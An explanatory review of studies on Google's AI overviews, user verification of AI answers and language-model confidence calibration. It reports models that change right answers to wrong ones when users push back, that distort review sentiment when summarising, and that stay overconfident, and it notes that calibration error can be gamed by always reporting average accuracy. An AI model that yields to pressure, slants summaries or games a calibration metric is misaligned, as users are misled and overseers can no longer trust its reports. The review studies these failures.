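The answers improved but became harder to confirm by following the links. Sometimes the linked page had the right information, but the overview got it wrong. For example, Google found the Classical Music Hall of Fame's website, which lists Yo-Yo Ma as a member, but still told the user there was no record of his induction.

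Under Oumi's strict standard for support, an overview fails if any claim in it lacks support, even a side remark, whereas the accuracy figure covers only the answer to the question. Oumi also checked claims only against the passages that Google's links pointed to. It acknowledges that Gemini may have used other text from the same pages, so some claims it counted as unsupported may have had support elsewhere on those pages.

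Google objected that SimpleQA contains errors and does not resemble what people search for, and its spokesperson said the study had "serious holes". The Decoder adds that SimpleQA's creators chose questions that at least one AI model had got wrong, which makes failures more likely than in ordinary use. Oumi replied that Gemini models' scores on Google's own corrected version of the test are within about three percentage points of their SimpleQA scores. This addresses the complaint about errors but not the one about unusual questions. Oumi also used another AI model to do the checking, and tested only a small sample of its judgements by hand.

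These objections cast more doubt on the 91% than on the change between the two rounds, because Oumi used the same questions both times. If the newer overviews were longer, that could still explain part of the fall in support, since a longer overview has more chances to include an unsupported claim.

The most quoted result, from The Indian Express' *How accurate are Google’s AI overviews?* (a reprint of the New York Times report), is that Google gives tens of millions of wrong answers an hour. Google handles more than 5 trillion searches a year, or about 570 million an hour. If 42% of them show an overview and 9% of overviews are wrong, that makes about 22 million errors an hour. But the 9% comes from questions chosen for their difficulty, and nobody has shown that it applies to everyday searches, such as those about football scores or how to boil an egg.

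Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery have since measured how often cited pages support an overview's claims, using a more natural set of searches. They used a language model to split 7,491 overviews from spring 2026 into 98,020 claims and compare each claim with the full text of the cited pages. The model found support for 89% of the claims. Another 7.0% did not appear in any cited page, a cited page contradicted 2.7%, and the cited pages disagreed with each other about 1.4%. Human reviewers checked 100 of the model's verdicts and agreed with 98.

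The 11% is probably too high. The researchers could not read social media posts, and if those posts supported every doubtful claim in the overviews that cited them, the figure would drop to about 5.3%. Some weather pages had also changed by the time the researchers collected them, so a forecast that was accurate when Google wrote it could look unsupported. Health had the highest share of supported claims among the 19 topics, at about 95%.

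The two studies differ greatly on individual claims (Oumi found support for only 67%), but their results for whole overviews are much closer. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery found that 42% of overviews had support for every claim, compared with 44% of Oumi's correct answers in February. Overviews in Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery's sample averaged about 13 claims, so even a low rate of unsupported claims affects most overviews. This matters little to someone who wanted one fact and got it, but more to someone who copies the whole overview into a report.

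Citing more credible sources might not help much. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery found almost no relationship between the credibility of the sources and the share of claims they supported (a correlation of about 0.05). They also found that overviews cited more credible sites than the ordinary results did, whereas Aral and colleagues had found the opposite. The two teams used different credibility ratings and queries, so it isn't clear whether Google's choice of sources improved or the findings differ because of the methods.

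Neither study shows how often overviews are accurate on ordinary searches, because Oumi tested accuracy on difficult questions and Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery measured only whether claims were supported. The Decoder points out that Oumi's test also doesn't show whether people would have got better answers from the ordinary search results.

### Fewer clicks

Agarwal and Sen tested what overviews do to clicks by removing them from people's browsers. They recruited 1,065 US adults to use a Chrome extension for two weeks in early 2026. For one group, the extension hid every overview and moved the other results up. A control group saw Google as normal. More than 95% of people in both groups said afterwards that they had noticed no change or were not sure. The extension recorded when Google would have shown an overview, so the researchers could compare the two groups on the same kind of search.

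| Searches that triggered an overview | Overview shown | Overview hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks to outside websites (excluding advertisements) per search | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| Searches with no such click | 72% | 54% |

Overviews reduced clicks by 38%. On searches that triggered no overview, the two groups clicked about equally often (0.63 and 0.66 clicks per search), so it is unlikely that the extension affected behaviour in some other way. *No Cure Without Evidence?* (Radsch, 2026) describes a later draft with almost the same results, in which the effect reversed when the researchers switched the groups.

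An overview at the top of the page cut clicks per search from 0.23 to 0.12 on the first ordinary result, from 0.09 to 0.04 on the second and from 0.05 to 0.02 on the third. Each result lost around half its clicks or slightly more. The cascade model predicts this pattern if about half the people who would have clicked found the overview good enough and stopped there. Overviews lower on the page had no measurable effect on clicks, but Google chooses where to put them, so the searches with lower overviews may have differed in other ways.

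Chapekis and colleagues at the Pew Research Center had earlier found a similar pattern in the browsing records of 900 US adults from March 2025. People clicked an ordinary result on 8% of visits to pages with an overview and 15% of visits to pages without one. They also ended their browsing session more often after seeing an overview (26% against 16%). These differences remained after the researchers allowed for the length and wording of the query, though searches that trigger overviews may be easier to answer without a click. The researchers also had to rerun the searches in April to see which ones produced an overview, so they probably misclassified some pages. On its own, this is weak evidence of cause and effect, but it agrees with the experiment.

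Few people open the pages an overview cites. Chapekis and colleagues recorded a click on a cited source in about 1% of visits. In the later draft of Agarwal and Sen's paper, people made an average of 0.37 outside clicks per search, and about 7% of those clicks were on citations, or roughly one in every 40 searches. When an overview misstates its source, most people must therefore miss the error unless they already know the answer or find it elsewhere.

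Fewer clicks don't necessarily mean that people are worse off. Search engineers use the term "good abandonment" for a search that ends without a click because the results page has already answered the question. Hwang, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring User Success in Randomized Search Experiments* that a click can lead to a useless page and that a search without a click can be successful. A search can also end without a click because someone read an overview, doubted it and gave up.

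In Agarwal and Sen's experiment, people with and without overviews gave almost identical ratings for their satisfaction with Google, the quality of the information and how easy it was to find. Radsch concludes that overviews give users nothing, which goes further than the evidence. The survey asked for general impressions on five-point scales after two weeks. It did not measure whether people got correct answers or how much time they saved, and people may save a little time on many searches without changing their opinion of Google.

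Google has defended overviews by arguing that the remaining clicks are of higher quality. *Google AI Overviews Study Finds Lost Clicks Weren't Lower Quality* (Southern, 2026) reports that an update to the experiment found no sign of this. People who clicked through to a site stayed about as long, and were about as likely to return to the search page, with or without overviews.

The reduction in clicks was larger among people who had said beforehand that they were comfortable using AI tools. The reduction did not differ measurably between people with high and low trust in AI information, although the experiment could have missed a modest difference.

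### Whether a summary changes opinions

Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, tested whether people adopt a summary's point of view. (This is a different Xu from the one who audited Google's overviews.) The team registered its hypotheses in advance and recruited 2,004 US adults in April 2025. Each person saw a mock page of search results about either raw milk, fluoride in drinking water, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food.

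Every page had twelve results, in random order and with invented web addresses. Four stressed benefits, four stressed harms and four were neutral. About a fifth of the participants saw only these results. The others also saw a 100-word summary, either at the top or in the middle of the page. The researchers had GPT-4o write the summaries from the twelve results and told it to mention only the benefits or only the harms. The summaries contained no information that was missing from the results.

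Participants then rated the subject on three six-point scales (for example, from harmful to beneficial), which the researchers averaged into one attitude score. Participants also said how likely they were to consume the product and whether they supported restrictions on it. The table shows how far each kind of summary shifted responses compared with no summary. Each shift is given in points on the six-point scale, then in standard deviations in brackets. Positive numbers are shifts in favour of the product or practice.

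| | Summary of benefits | Summary of harms |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude | +0.38 (0.25) | −0.40 (−0.27) |
| Intended behaviour | +0.15 (0.09), not significant | −0.35 (−0.21) |
| View on policy | +0.06 (0.04), not significant | −0.34 (−0.23) |

Attitudes moved by about a quarter of a standard deviation towards the side the summary took. With a shift of that size, about 60% of the people who saw a summary of benefits would be more favourable than the average person who saw no summary, compared with 50% if the summary had no effect. The shift is modest, but it came from a short passage that people saw once.

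The effects on intentions and policy were weaker. Xu and colleagues report that summaries influenced both, based on a significant result from a test of both kinds of summary together. When each kind was tested separately, only summaries of harms had a measurable effect. But a direct comparison found no significant difference between the two kinds, so the results don't show that summaries of harms are more persuasive than summaries of benefits.

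Placement mattered little. Summaries at the top moved attitudes slightly further than summaries in the middle (by 0.15 points for benefits, which was not significant, and 0.26 for harms), and placement had no measurable effect on intentions or policy views. This seems to conflict with Agarwal and Sen's finding that only overviews at the top reduced clicks. But participants in the attitude study were told to browse the mock page, so they probably saw the summary wherever it was. Someone using Google may have clicked on a result before reaching an overview further down.

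The experiment doesn't show that people were persuaded because the text came from an AI, since no group saw the same passage under a journalist's name or as an ordinary search result. A one-sided summary also gives readers more of one side, so the shift may be another exposure effect, like those in the experiments on ranked results. People spent about as long on pages with a summary as on pages without one, even though there was more to read. Xu and colleagues take this as evidence that extra reading time did not cause the shift. It also suggests that people who read the summary spent less time on the balanced results around it, which supports the exposure explanation.

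Summaries of benefits had more effect on people who said they knew little about the subject and on people who trusted AI more. The effect of summaries of harms on attitudes showed no such pattern. The researchers asked about knowledge and trust only after participants had seen the page, so a persuasive summary may itself have raised someone's trust in AI.

Mock pages let researchers change one thing at a time, but they leave out much of what happens in a real search. Participants could not click on anything, had not chosen the question, and answered immediately afterwards. Someone who looks up raw milk because their child is ill has more reason to read carefully. The web addresses were invented, so a warning that would normally carry a health agency's name had no more authority than the claim next to it. A one-sided summary might therefore sway people less when it appears above real results.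 The size of the effect applies only to summaries that leave out one side entirely. The experiment did not test balanced summaries or measure how often Google's real summaries are this one-sided.

### When the summary replaces the original

A model can also slant a summary without anyone telling it to. UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* describes a study in which language models summarised product reviews and changed the sentiment of the original in 26.5% of cases, for example from negative to positive. The researchers then asked 70 people to read either original reviews of products such as headsets and radios or summaries of those reviews. Those who read summaries said they would buy the product in 84% of cases, compared with 52% for those who read the originals.

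These readers saw the summary instead of the source, whereas the participants in Xu and colleagues' experiment saw both, so these readers were closer to someone who reads an overview and clicks on nothing. The difference of 32 percentage points is very large, but the researchers had picked examples in which the summary changed the tone drastically. If only the 26.5% of summaries that changed the sentiment affected people, and every one of them raised purchases by 32 points, the average increase over all summaries would be about 8 points, and less if some of them made a good review sound worse. These readers also said what they would buy but did not spend any money.

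The models were GPT-3.5 Turbo and five open models with at most 27 billion parameters each. All are far behind the best models of late 2026, so the rate at which they distorted reviews may not apply to current products. The readers' reaction is less likely to be out of date, because someone who sees only a favourable summary cannot tell that the review was unfavourable, whichever model wrote the summary.

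## When users check an AI answer

Few people open the pages an AI summary links to, though they may check the summary in other ways. Chatbot answers often have no links to open. Verification means testing an answer against other evidence. Researchers have studied it by giving people questions that an AI gets wrong, logging the pages people visit, and reading what people write back to chatbots.

### The steps of a check

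A person who gets a wrong answer has to get through several steps to correct it:

1. *Noticing a reason to doubt.* A fluent wrong answer may give no reason, especially to someone new to the subject.
2. *Choosing to check.* A person may have doubts but decide that the answer is good enough, or that checking is too much trouble.
3. *Finding independent evidence.* The person may ask the same assistant again, or find several pages that copied the same mistake.
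4. *Judging the evidence.* Sources may conflict, or the person may misread them.
5. *Changing one's mind.* The person may keep the assistant's answer anyway, perhaps because it came first.

Losses compound at each step. Suppose half the people who get a wrong answer notice a reason to doubt it, 60% of those decide to check, 80% of those find independent evidence, 80% judge it correctly and 90% then change their answer. About 17 in 100 would correct the error. If everyone who looked for evidence found it, the number would rise to 22, but if everyone noticed a reason for doubt, it would double to 35. The rule for when a check is worthwhile used d for the chance that a check fixes an error. In this example, d covers the last three steps and would be about 0.58.

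Some people check AI answers out of habit rather than distrust. Participants in the survey *Verification Without Distrust* (2026) repeatedly described checking this way. One wrote that they usually trusted the chatbot's response but always checked it.

### A wrong figure in a car comparison

Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*, asked 90 people to imagine that they ran an urban delivery service. They had to pick the SUV with more cargo space for its length from each of five pairs. One group used a search engine that returned links. The other used a tool built on GPT-3.5, which answered in prose without links and could not refer back to earlier questions.

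| | Ordinary search | Search with a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per task | 3.4 minutes | 1.6 minutes |
| Average queries per task | 2.5 | 1.9 |
| Correct on the first four tasks | 92% | 95% |
| Correct on the fifth task | 93% | 47% |

The small difference on the first four tasks was not statistically significant. For the fifth, the researchers had picked a car that the model tended to get wrong, the Toyota 4Runner. The model often gave the cargo space with the rear seats up, although the task specified seats folded down, and this made the roomier car look like the smaller one. As in Skitka's simulator experiments, the aid failed on a task that people did well without it. If only one task in 20 were like this, the language model would lower overall accuracy by about 2 percentage points and still halve the time.

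Whether someone got the wrong figure depended on how they worded the query, because the tool always gave the same response to the same words. The 51 people who used it for the fifth task did as follows:

| Queries on the fifth task | People | Chose correctly |
|---|---|---|
| One | 30 | 7 |
| Two | 10 | 6 |
| Four or more | 11 | 11 |

Of the people who made only one query, 23 chose wrongly, and most of them had pasted the question from the task into the search box. The seven who chose correctly had mostly rewritten it in their own words. Everyone who made at least four queries, enough to ask for each measurement of each car separately, got accurate figures.

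Nobody caught the error, including the people who made more queries. People chose correctly when the tool gave them the right information and wrongly when it didn't, so the 47% is the share who happened to get a right answer. All 27 people who got a wrong answer accepted it, and none of them went back to ask about a particular car or measurement.

These people seem to have failed at the first step. After the experiment, the group using the language model rated its results as no less reliable than the other group rated those from ordinary search, although more than half of the language model's users had just received false information. They also had little to check the answers against, because the tool showed no sources and the instructions didn't allow them to look outside the experiment. They could only have asked the same model in a different way, which barely counts as verification, although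 it would have worked here.

The researchers ran both experiments in spring 2023. Current models make fewer such mistakes, but how people respond to mistakes they can't see may have changed less.

### Highlighting the doubtful figures

In a second experiment with 120 people, Spatharioti and colleagues warned some participants about numbers that might be wrong. Everyone used a tool built on the older GPT-3, which let the researchers see the probability the model assigned to each number as it wrote it. One group saw plain text, another saw numbers with a probability of 50% or less in red, and a third saw those numbers in red and the rest in green. Participants made three car comparisons, and the model was likely to get the last one wrong.

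On that last comparison, 26% of people with plain text chose correctly, compared with 53% of those who saw only red and 58% of those who saw both colours. The improvement came mainly from people who saw a red figure and asked again.

Highlighting did more than make people generally cautious, because the extra follow-up questions were mostly about the answers that needed checking. In the plain-text group, 19 people started both the second and third tasks with one complex question comparing the two cars. All 19 were right on the second task and wrong on the third, but only two asked a meaningful follow-up question on either. In the groups with highlighting, 5 of the 24 people who started this way asked a follow-up on the second task, and 15 of 31 did on the third. Even with highlighting, about half did not follow up on the third task.

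These were close to ideal conditions for a warning. The researchers had given the model the correct measurements for everything except the first query of the last task, so the red marks mostly appeared where the errors were, and asking the same tool a second question would return the right figure. In ordinary use, a model can give a wrong answer with high confidence and repeat it when asked again. The experiment shows that many people will act on a good warning, but not how often a real product could give one.

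### When ordinary search is one click away

Both car experiments confined people to one tool. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, gave 199 people a chatbot and let them use anything else they liked. Each person answered six multiple-choice questions, such as which non-primate animals were the first to recognise themselves in a mirror. The chatbot's answer was already on the page, and a button below it opened Google's results for the question. For each person, the chatbot's answers were right on three questions and wrong on the other three, assigned at random. A browser extension logged the pages people visited.

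On average, about 62% of people visited at least one other page for each question, but most people either always looked at ordinary web pages (as opposed to other AI tools) or never did. 82 people looked at them on all six questions, 63 on none, and 54 on some. Yet when the researchers asked how people had decided what to trust, 115 described checking under certain conditions, such as when an answer sounded wrong. People may believe they are more selective than they are, although the researchers did not ask how often they had checked.

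Whether the chatbot's answer was right had no measurable effect on whether people looked elsewhere. They spent as much effort checking right answers as wrong ones, which we would expect if they could not tell beforehand which were wrong.

Yazan and colleagues conclude that the decision to check depends mainly on the person. People who trusted chatbots less were much more likely to visit other pages. People were also more likely to visit ordinary web pages when they thought a question was hard for the chatbot. But the researchers asked about trust at the end of the experiment, and about difficulty after each answer. Someone who had checked answers and found them wrong would have good reason to report low trust, so low trust may have been a result of checking as well as a cause.

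Viewing more web pages was not associated with more accurate answers. The questions were hard to settle by searching, because the researchers had chosen ones on which sources conflict and had taken the wrong options from misleading search results. One question asked when a country first recognised internet access as a basic human right. The correct option was 2009, for France, but the chatbot answered 2000, the year Estonia gave internet access a legal basis. A person could find good sources for both dates and still not know which one the question meant. People who knew more about AI did not check more often, but they were more often right when the chatbot was wrong, so they may have been better at judging what they found.

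People who consulted other AI tools got more answers right, and Yazan and colleagues suggest using a second AI to check the first. Their analysis gives little support for this, because a given person was no more accurate on the questions where they visited more AI pages than usual. People who use several tools may be more accurate regardless of whether they consult a second AI.

The experiment had no group without access to search, so it can't show how much that access reduced overreliance. It probably overstates how often people check. Most people who started the survey left when they learned they had to install the extension, and those who stayed knew it was recording them.

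### Tone and the opening of sources

About half of the people in this experiment used a warm version of the chatbot. It gave the same answers but began with "Amazing question!", used emojis and ended with a friendly offer of more help. Warmth had no measurable effect on whether people checked the answers, but it roughly doubled the odds that they agreed with a wrong one, which would raise a 40% chance of agreeing to about 58%.

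Yazan and colleagues stress that warmth increased agreement with the chatbot when it was wrong. However, the estimated effect on agreement with right answers was almost as large and only just missed statistical significance (p = 0.057, compared with 0.030 for wrong answers). A simpler reading is that warmth makes people slightly more inclined to agree with the chatbot, whether it is right or wrong. Warmth did not measurably reduce people's accuracy on the questions the chatbot got wrong, perhaps because many who rejected its answer chose another wrong option.

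Tone may also affect whether people open the sources a chatbot provides. In *The effect of agent persona on source-clicking, reliance and trust* (Degachi, Niforatos and Kortuem, 2026), 57 people clicked through a prewritten conversation about coffee and heart health. The assistant was friendly in one version, with emojis and jokes, and scientific in the other, with statistics and technical terms. Each of its three replies had two links to accurate pages, and one reply contained a factual error.

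Two-thirds of the participants (38 of 57) opened no links. People with the friendly assistant loaded source pages more often, though tone alone did not predict how many different links they clicked. The researchers had expected the scientific assistant to seem more credible and so give people less reason to check. People with low health literacy, who had more difficulty finding and using health information, instead opened more sources with the scientific assistant, perhaps because they had trouble following it.

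The difference in how often people loaded source pages is weak evidence about the effect of tone. Four people loaded source pages more than 20 times each while most loaded none, so those four could have produced the difference. The researchers also used a statistical model suited to counts that vary much less than these did, which tends to make chance differences look significant. Tone had no measurable effect on how often people agreed with the assistant or answered correctly.

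Participants' comments about the links are more informative. One used chatbots to get information in one place and would go to Google for other web pages. Another was satisfied because the assistant had supplied links, but had not opened them. Links can therefore reassure people who never read them, which is a problem because the pages linked in AI summaries often do not support the answer.

Other participants made mistakes when judging the information. Some had correct information but drew the wrong conclusion from it. At least one reached the right answer from the assistant's false figure, by reasoning that 500 mg was close enough to a supposed danger level of 600 mg.

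### What people write back

*Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) analysed 489,283 exchanges from real conversations, each consisting of an assistant's answer and the user's next message. Some came from publicly shared ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok or Perplexity conversations, and the rest from ChatGPT users who had agreed to contribute theirs. A language model classified the messages. In 368,644 exchanges, the user was replying to a checkable claim or recommendation. In 28.7% of these, the user asked the assistant to support its answer, as in "Are you sure?", or disputed it.

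The answers gave users little to check. Only 1.33% contained an explicit link, while 31.9% had language invoking an outside authority, such as "research suggests". This 24-to-1 ratio is probably too high. A person reviewed about 20 of the answers flagged for such language and found that about a third were false alarms, which would lower the ratio to about 16 to 1. The saved conversations also omit some of the links that users saw. For example, only 0.5% of the saved answers from Perplexity, a search product that shows its sources, contained an explicit link.

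The wording of an answer barely predicted whether the user would question it. Users asked for support only slightly more often after answers that expressed uncertainty. The topic of the conversation predicted questioning better, but still poorly. Questioning was concentrated in certain conversations. In the top tenth of conversations with at least five relevant exchanges, users questioned or disputed about 70% or more of the answers. This resembles the split between habitual checkers and non-checkers in Yazan's experiment, but repeated mistakes by the assistant would produce the same pattern.

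The 28.7% measures visible doubt, and it could be higher or lower than the rate of verification. A user who confirms an answer elsewhere and then continues the conversation looks the same as one who never doubted it. A user who finds that the answer is false and leaves is missing from the analysis, which requires a next message. Asking the same assistant "Are you sure?" shows doubt, but it is verification only if the assistant responds with outside evidence.

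Transcripts also can't show whether the answers users doubted were wrong. Biswas and Lin did not assess whether the answers were correct, so they counted a user who "corrects" a true statement the same as one who catches an error. Suppose 10 answers in 100 are wrong and users question 29. They might have questioned all 10 wrong answers and 19 correct ones, or 29 correct answers and none of the wrong ones.

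### How common checking is

Estimates of how often people check range from 1% to 68%, depending on what researchers count.

| What people did | How often | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Said they always verify factual content | 68% of people | *Verification Without Distrust* |
| Visited another page before answering a question | About 62% of answers | Yazan and colleagues |
| Opened at least one source in a short health conversation | 33% of people | Degachi and colleagues |
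| Questioned or disputed an answer in the next message | 28.7% of relevant replies | Biswas and Lin |
| Clicked a source cited in a Google AI overview | 1% of visits | Chapekis and colleagues |

The 62% is probably far above the normal rate of checking, because half the answers were wrong, each had a search button next to it, and people earned a little more for being right. Laboratory conditions do not always encourage checking, however. In the car experiments, hardly anyone questioned a plain-text answer when they had no sources to open and no search engine beside the tool.

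The 1% click rate that Chapekis and colleagues found is too low to use as an estimate of how often people check answers, because people can check an answer without clicking its links. Only about 1% of the ordinary web pages that Yazan's participants visited were pages the chatbot had linked to. Chapekis and colleagues also counted clicks on only the first three links in each overview.

Other click records give a rough upper limit on how often people check AI overviews. In Agarwal and Sen's experiment, people clicked through to an outside website on only 28% of searches that showed an overview, and probably not all of those clicks were checks. The limit is rough because people could have checked some of the other overviews by searching again or asking someone.

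This is hard to reconcile with the 68% of people who said they always verify facts, unless they were thinking mainly of answers that mattered to them. People made more modest claims in another survey, *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), rating how often they double-checked AI answers only a little above the middle of the scale. In that survey, 38.9% said that high stakes prompted them to check. People may also remember being more careful than they were, as the pilots did in the engine-fire experiment.

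A low rate of checking can be sensible, so to tell whether people check too little, researchers need to know how often they check wrong answers. Click records and transcripts don't contain that information, but the experiments do, because the researchers knew which answers were wrong. In Yazan's experiment, people were no more likely to look up a wrong answer than a right one. In the car experiments, people were more likely to question a wrong answer only when the tool marked its doubtful figures in red.

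## How a model's confidence reaches the user

The red marks in the car experiment were based on a signal that every language model produces. As a model writes, it assigns a probability to each word or part of a word that could come next, and these probabilities tend to be lower when the answer is wrong. Most users see only the wording of the answer and judge from that how likely it is to be right. A warning can therefore fail because the model's probabilities are a poor guide to whether the answer is right, because its wording doesn't reflect them, or because the user misreads the wording.

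### Three ways to score confidence

To calculate *expected calibration error* (ECE), researchers sort answers into groups by confidence, such as 80–90% and 90–100%. They take the gap between average confidence and the share of right answers in each group, then average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

ECE = sum over groups of (answers in group ÷ all answers) × |share right − average confidence|

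Suppose a model answers 200 questions. It assigns 90% confidence to 100 of its answers, of which 70 are correct, and 60% confidence to the other 100, of which 60 are correct. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.20 and 0, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.10.

The *Brier score* is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower scores are better. An answer given at 90% confidence adds 0.01 to the total if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong. The model in the example scores 0.245, slightly better than the 0.25 it would have scored with 50% confidence in every answer.

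Neither figure directly measures discrimination, so researchers use the *area under the curve* (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The table compares the model in the example with two others that also get 130 of 200 questions right.

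| Confidence stated | ECE | Brier score | AUC | Errors a user finds by checking the 100 least confident answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on 100 answers (70 right), 60% on 100 (60 right) | 0.10 | 0.245 | 0.55 | 40 of 70 |
| 65% on all 200 answers (130 right) | 0 | 0.228 | 0.50 | About 35 of 70 (the user has to pick at random) |
| 95% on 100 answers (95 right), 35% on 100 (35 right) | 0 | 0.138 | 0.83 | 65 of 70 |

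A model that is right 65% of the time and reports 65% confidence in every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for picking out its errors. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) points out that a developer could push ECE towards zero by having the model report its average accuracy every time. The Brier score is harder to game, because a model gets its best expected score by reporting its true chance of being right on each question. AUC depends only on how the answers rank by confidence, so it would not change if the model overstated every confidence by 20 points.

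Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider AUC less useful in practice than calibration, but that is debatable for users with limited time. Calibration helps a user decide whether an answer needs checking, but a user who can check only a few answers mainly needs to know which to check first.

### Probabilities inside the model

For a multiple-choice question, researchers can read off the probability that the model assigns to each letter. For a short answer, they can show the model its answer, ask whether it is true, and read off the probability of "true". Longer answers are harder, because a low probability may only mean that the model could have worded the same point differently. Researchers can instead ask the same question repeatedly and count how often the new answers contradict the first one, but this can miss mistakes that the model makes consistently.

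Internal probabilities are also harder to interpret when a model reasons before it answers. Once the model has written that the answer should be C, it will assign a high probability to C as its final answer, however weak the reasoning was. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* when they compared internal probabilities with stated confidence. They could not get the probabilities at all from one of the reasoning models, OpenAI's o3.

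Earlier research, including OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, found that models were fairly well calibrated after their initial training on text, and that further training with human feedback made their calibration worse. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) found the same pattern in six open models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families. The versions trained to follow instructions, used in the normal chat format, got 73% of questions right on average, compared with 68% for the versions with only the initial training. But their average expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.22, compared with 0.06.

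It is hard to say whether this still holds for the leading models because developers rarely publish calibration figures. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed the published reports on nine model families, including those for GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found that none reported calibration.

### How well models state their confidence

A user can ask a model how sure it is. In a preregistered study, Michael and colleagues put six sets of questions to 11 models and asked for a numerical confidence with each answer. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. They were overconfident on logic puzzles from a law-school admission test, but nearly all were underconfident on science trivia and reading comprehension. The nine-point average gap therefore depends on the mix of questions, and an easier test could have shown underconfidence on average.

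The LifeEval test varies difficulty while keeping everything else the same. It gives the model a person's sex and an age the person has already reached. The model guesses the person's age at death and estimates the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US life tables supply the actual probability. The models' stated confidence averaged 34.2% for a margin of one year, where the actual probability was 9.6%, and 80.5% for a margin of 20 years, where the actual probability was 92.0%.

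People show the same pattern, which psychologists call the *hard-easy effect*. It may arise simply because confidence follows accuracy only loosely, and so is too high where accuracy is low and too low where accuracy is high.

Models that reason at length before answering did much better on LifeEval than ordinary chat models:

| | Five reasoning models | Six chat models |
|---|---|---|
| Average stated confidence | 53.5% | 66.5% |
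| Average actual probability | 54.2% | 52.8% |
| ECE | 0.037 | 0.150 |
| Correlation between stated confidence and actual probability | 0.94 | 0.48 |
| Share of stated confidences that were multiples of 5% | 61.1% | 91.4% |

Both groups guessed about equally well, so the reasoning models' advantage was in judging how likely their guesses were to be right. The chat group included some small and old models, so reasoning may not explain the whole difference. LifeEval is also a favourable test, because a model can work out the odds from life tables it may have seen in training, and no such table exists for the chance that it has misread a web page.

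*ConfidenceBench* (2026) asked 15 models 200 questions and compared their Brier scores. Two models scored better than the human tester, but several scored worse than they would have by guessing at random and reporting suitably low confidence. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and newer models were not always better calibrated than older ones.

Models can partly tell which problems they will solve, even at the limit of their abilities. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra select 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it thought it had at least a 50% chance of settling, and give a probability for each. An audit removed 13, and the model tried to settle the remaining 87. Its forecasts had an AUC of 0.714. This may understate its ability to tell which problems it can solve, because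 it had already left out those it thought it would probably fail on.

A model's confidence in an answer can also depend on who appears to have given it. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense showed six models the same answers either as the model's own earlier reply or as part of the user's message. When the answer appeared to be the model's own, average confidence was 16 points higher as measured by internal probabilities, 18 points higher in stated percentages, and 27 points higher when the model chose from a verbal scale from "very low" to "very high". The effect varied greatly between models, with stated percentages rising by 35 points in the larger Qwen3 model but by only 1.5 points in the larger Llama model.

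In this experiment, the models had not chosen most of the answers presented as their own. The researchers presented all four options for each question, so three-quarters of the answers were wrong, and almost anything that lowered confidence would have improved calibration. The results do show that the framing changes confidence. If the same is true of the assistants people use, an assistant asked how sure it is of its last answer will tend to give too high a figure. The user might get a lower one by starting a new conversation and presenting the answer as their own.

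### Confidence over several turns

Most calibration tests ask a single question, but people who doubt an answer often write back. *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested models by following their first answers with a message urging them to change the answer. In the smallest Llama 3.1 model, expected calibration error (ECE) rose by between 10 and 20 points on three sets of questions. The model switched from right answers to wrong ones far more often than the reverse. In 23.7% of the conversations where its confidence rose, it had switched from a right answer to a wrong one. The researchers measured confidence from internal probabilities, so a product that displayed those probabilities would have shown users the misplaced confidence.

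These were small models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and the size of the effect differed among them. In Gemma 2, ECE rose by only about 4 to 6 points.

In *Self-Anchoring Calibration Drift in Large Language Models*, Harshavardhan (2026) tested larger models with neutral follow-ups, such as a request for more detail. Over five turns, Claude Sonnet 4.6's stated confidence fell by 3.2 points on average, while GPT-5.2's and Gemini 3.1 Pro's barely changed. Most of Claude's drop came from open-ended questions, where its confidence fell from about 87% to 78%. But the results cover only 15 questions per model, five of them open-ended.

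The same study reports large changes in calibration error that are hard to believe. When Harshavardhan put the same questions to Gemini repeatedly, each time in a new conversation, Gemini's expected calibration error fell from 0.327 to 0.005 after the first round. Gemini could not have learned anything between conversations, so the change probably reflects how the study scored the answers. A third of the questions had no single correct answer, so it is unclear what accuracy the confidence should have matched.

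### From probabilities to phrases

Assistants usually express doubt in phrases such as "I think" or "it is likely that", rather than in percentages. A model might use these phrases differently from people, but they could still be informative if it used them consistently. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested 13 models for this consistency on 11 sets of questions. For each phrase, they averaged the model's internal confidence across the sentences containing it. They estimated internal confidence from how consistent the model's answers were when they repeated the question.

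Within one set of questions, a model's average confidence when it used a phrase was a reasonable guide to its confidence in new sentences containing that phrase. The average was off by 0.08 to 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1, depending on the model. Across different sets, it was off by 0.12 to 0.29. A user who had learned from trivia questions how confident a model was when it used "probably" could therefore be misled when asking about medicine.

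Most models kept their phrases in roughly the same order of confidence across tasks. But much of this consistency came from counting unhedged sentences as a separate category. When Liu and Cohan removed those sentences, the correlation between rankings fell from 0.86 to 0.39 in Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 in the largest Qwen3 model. For these models, users could learn more from whether the model hedged than from which hedge it used.

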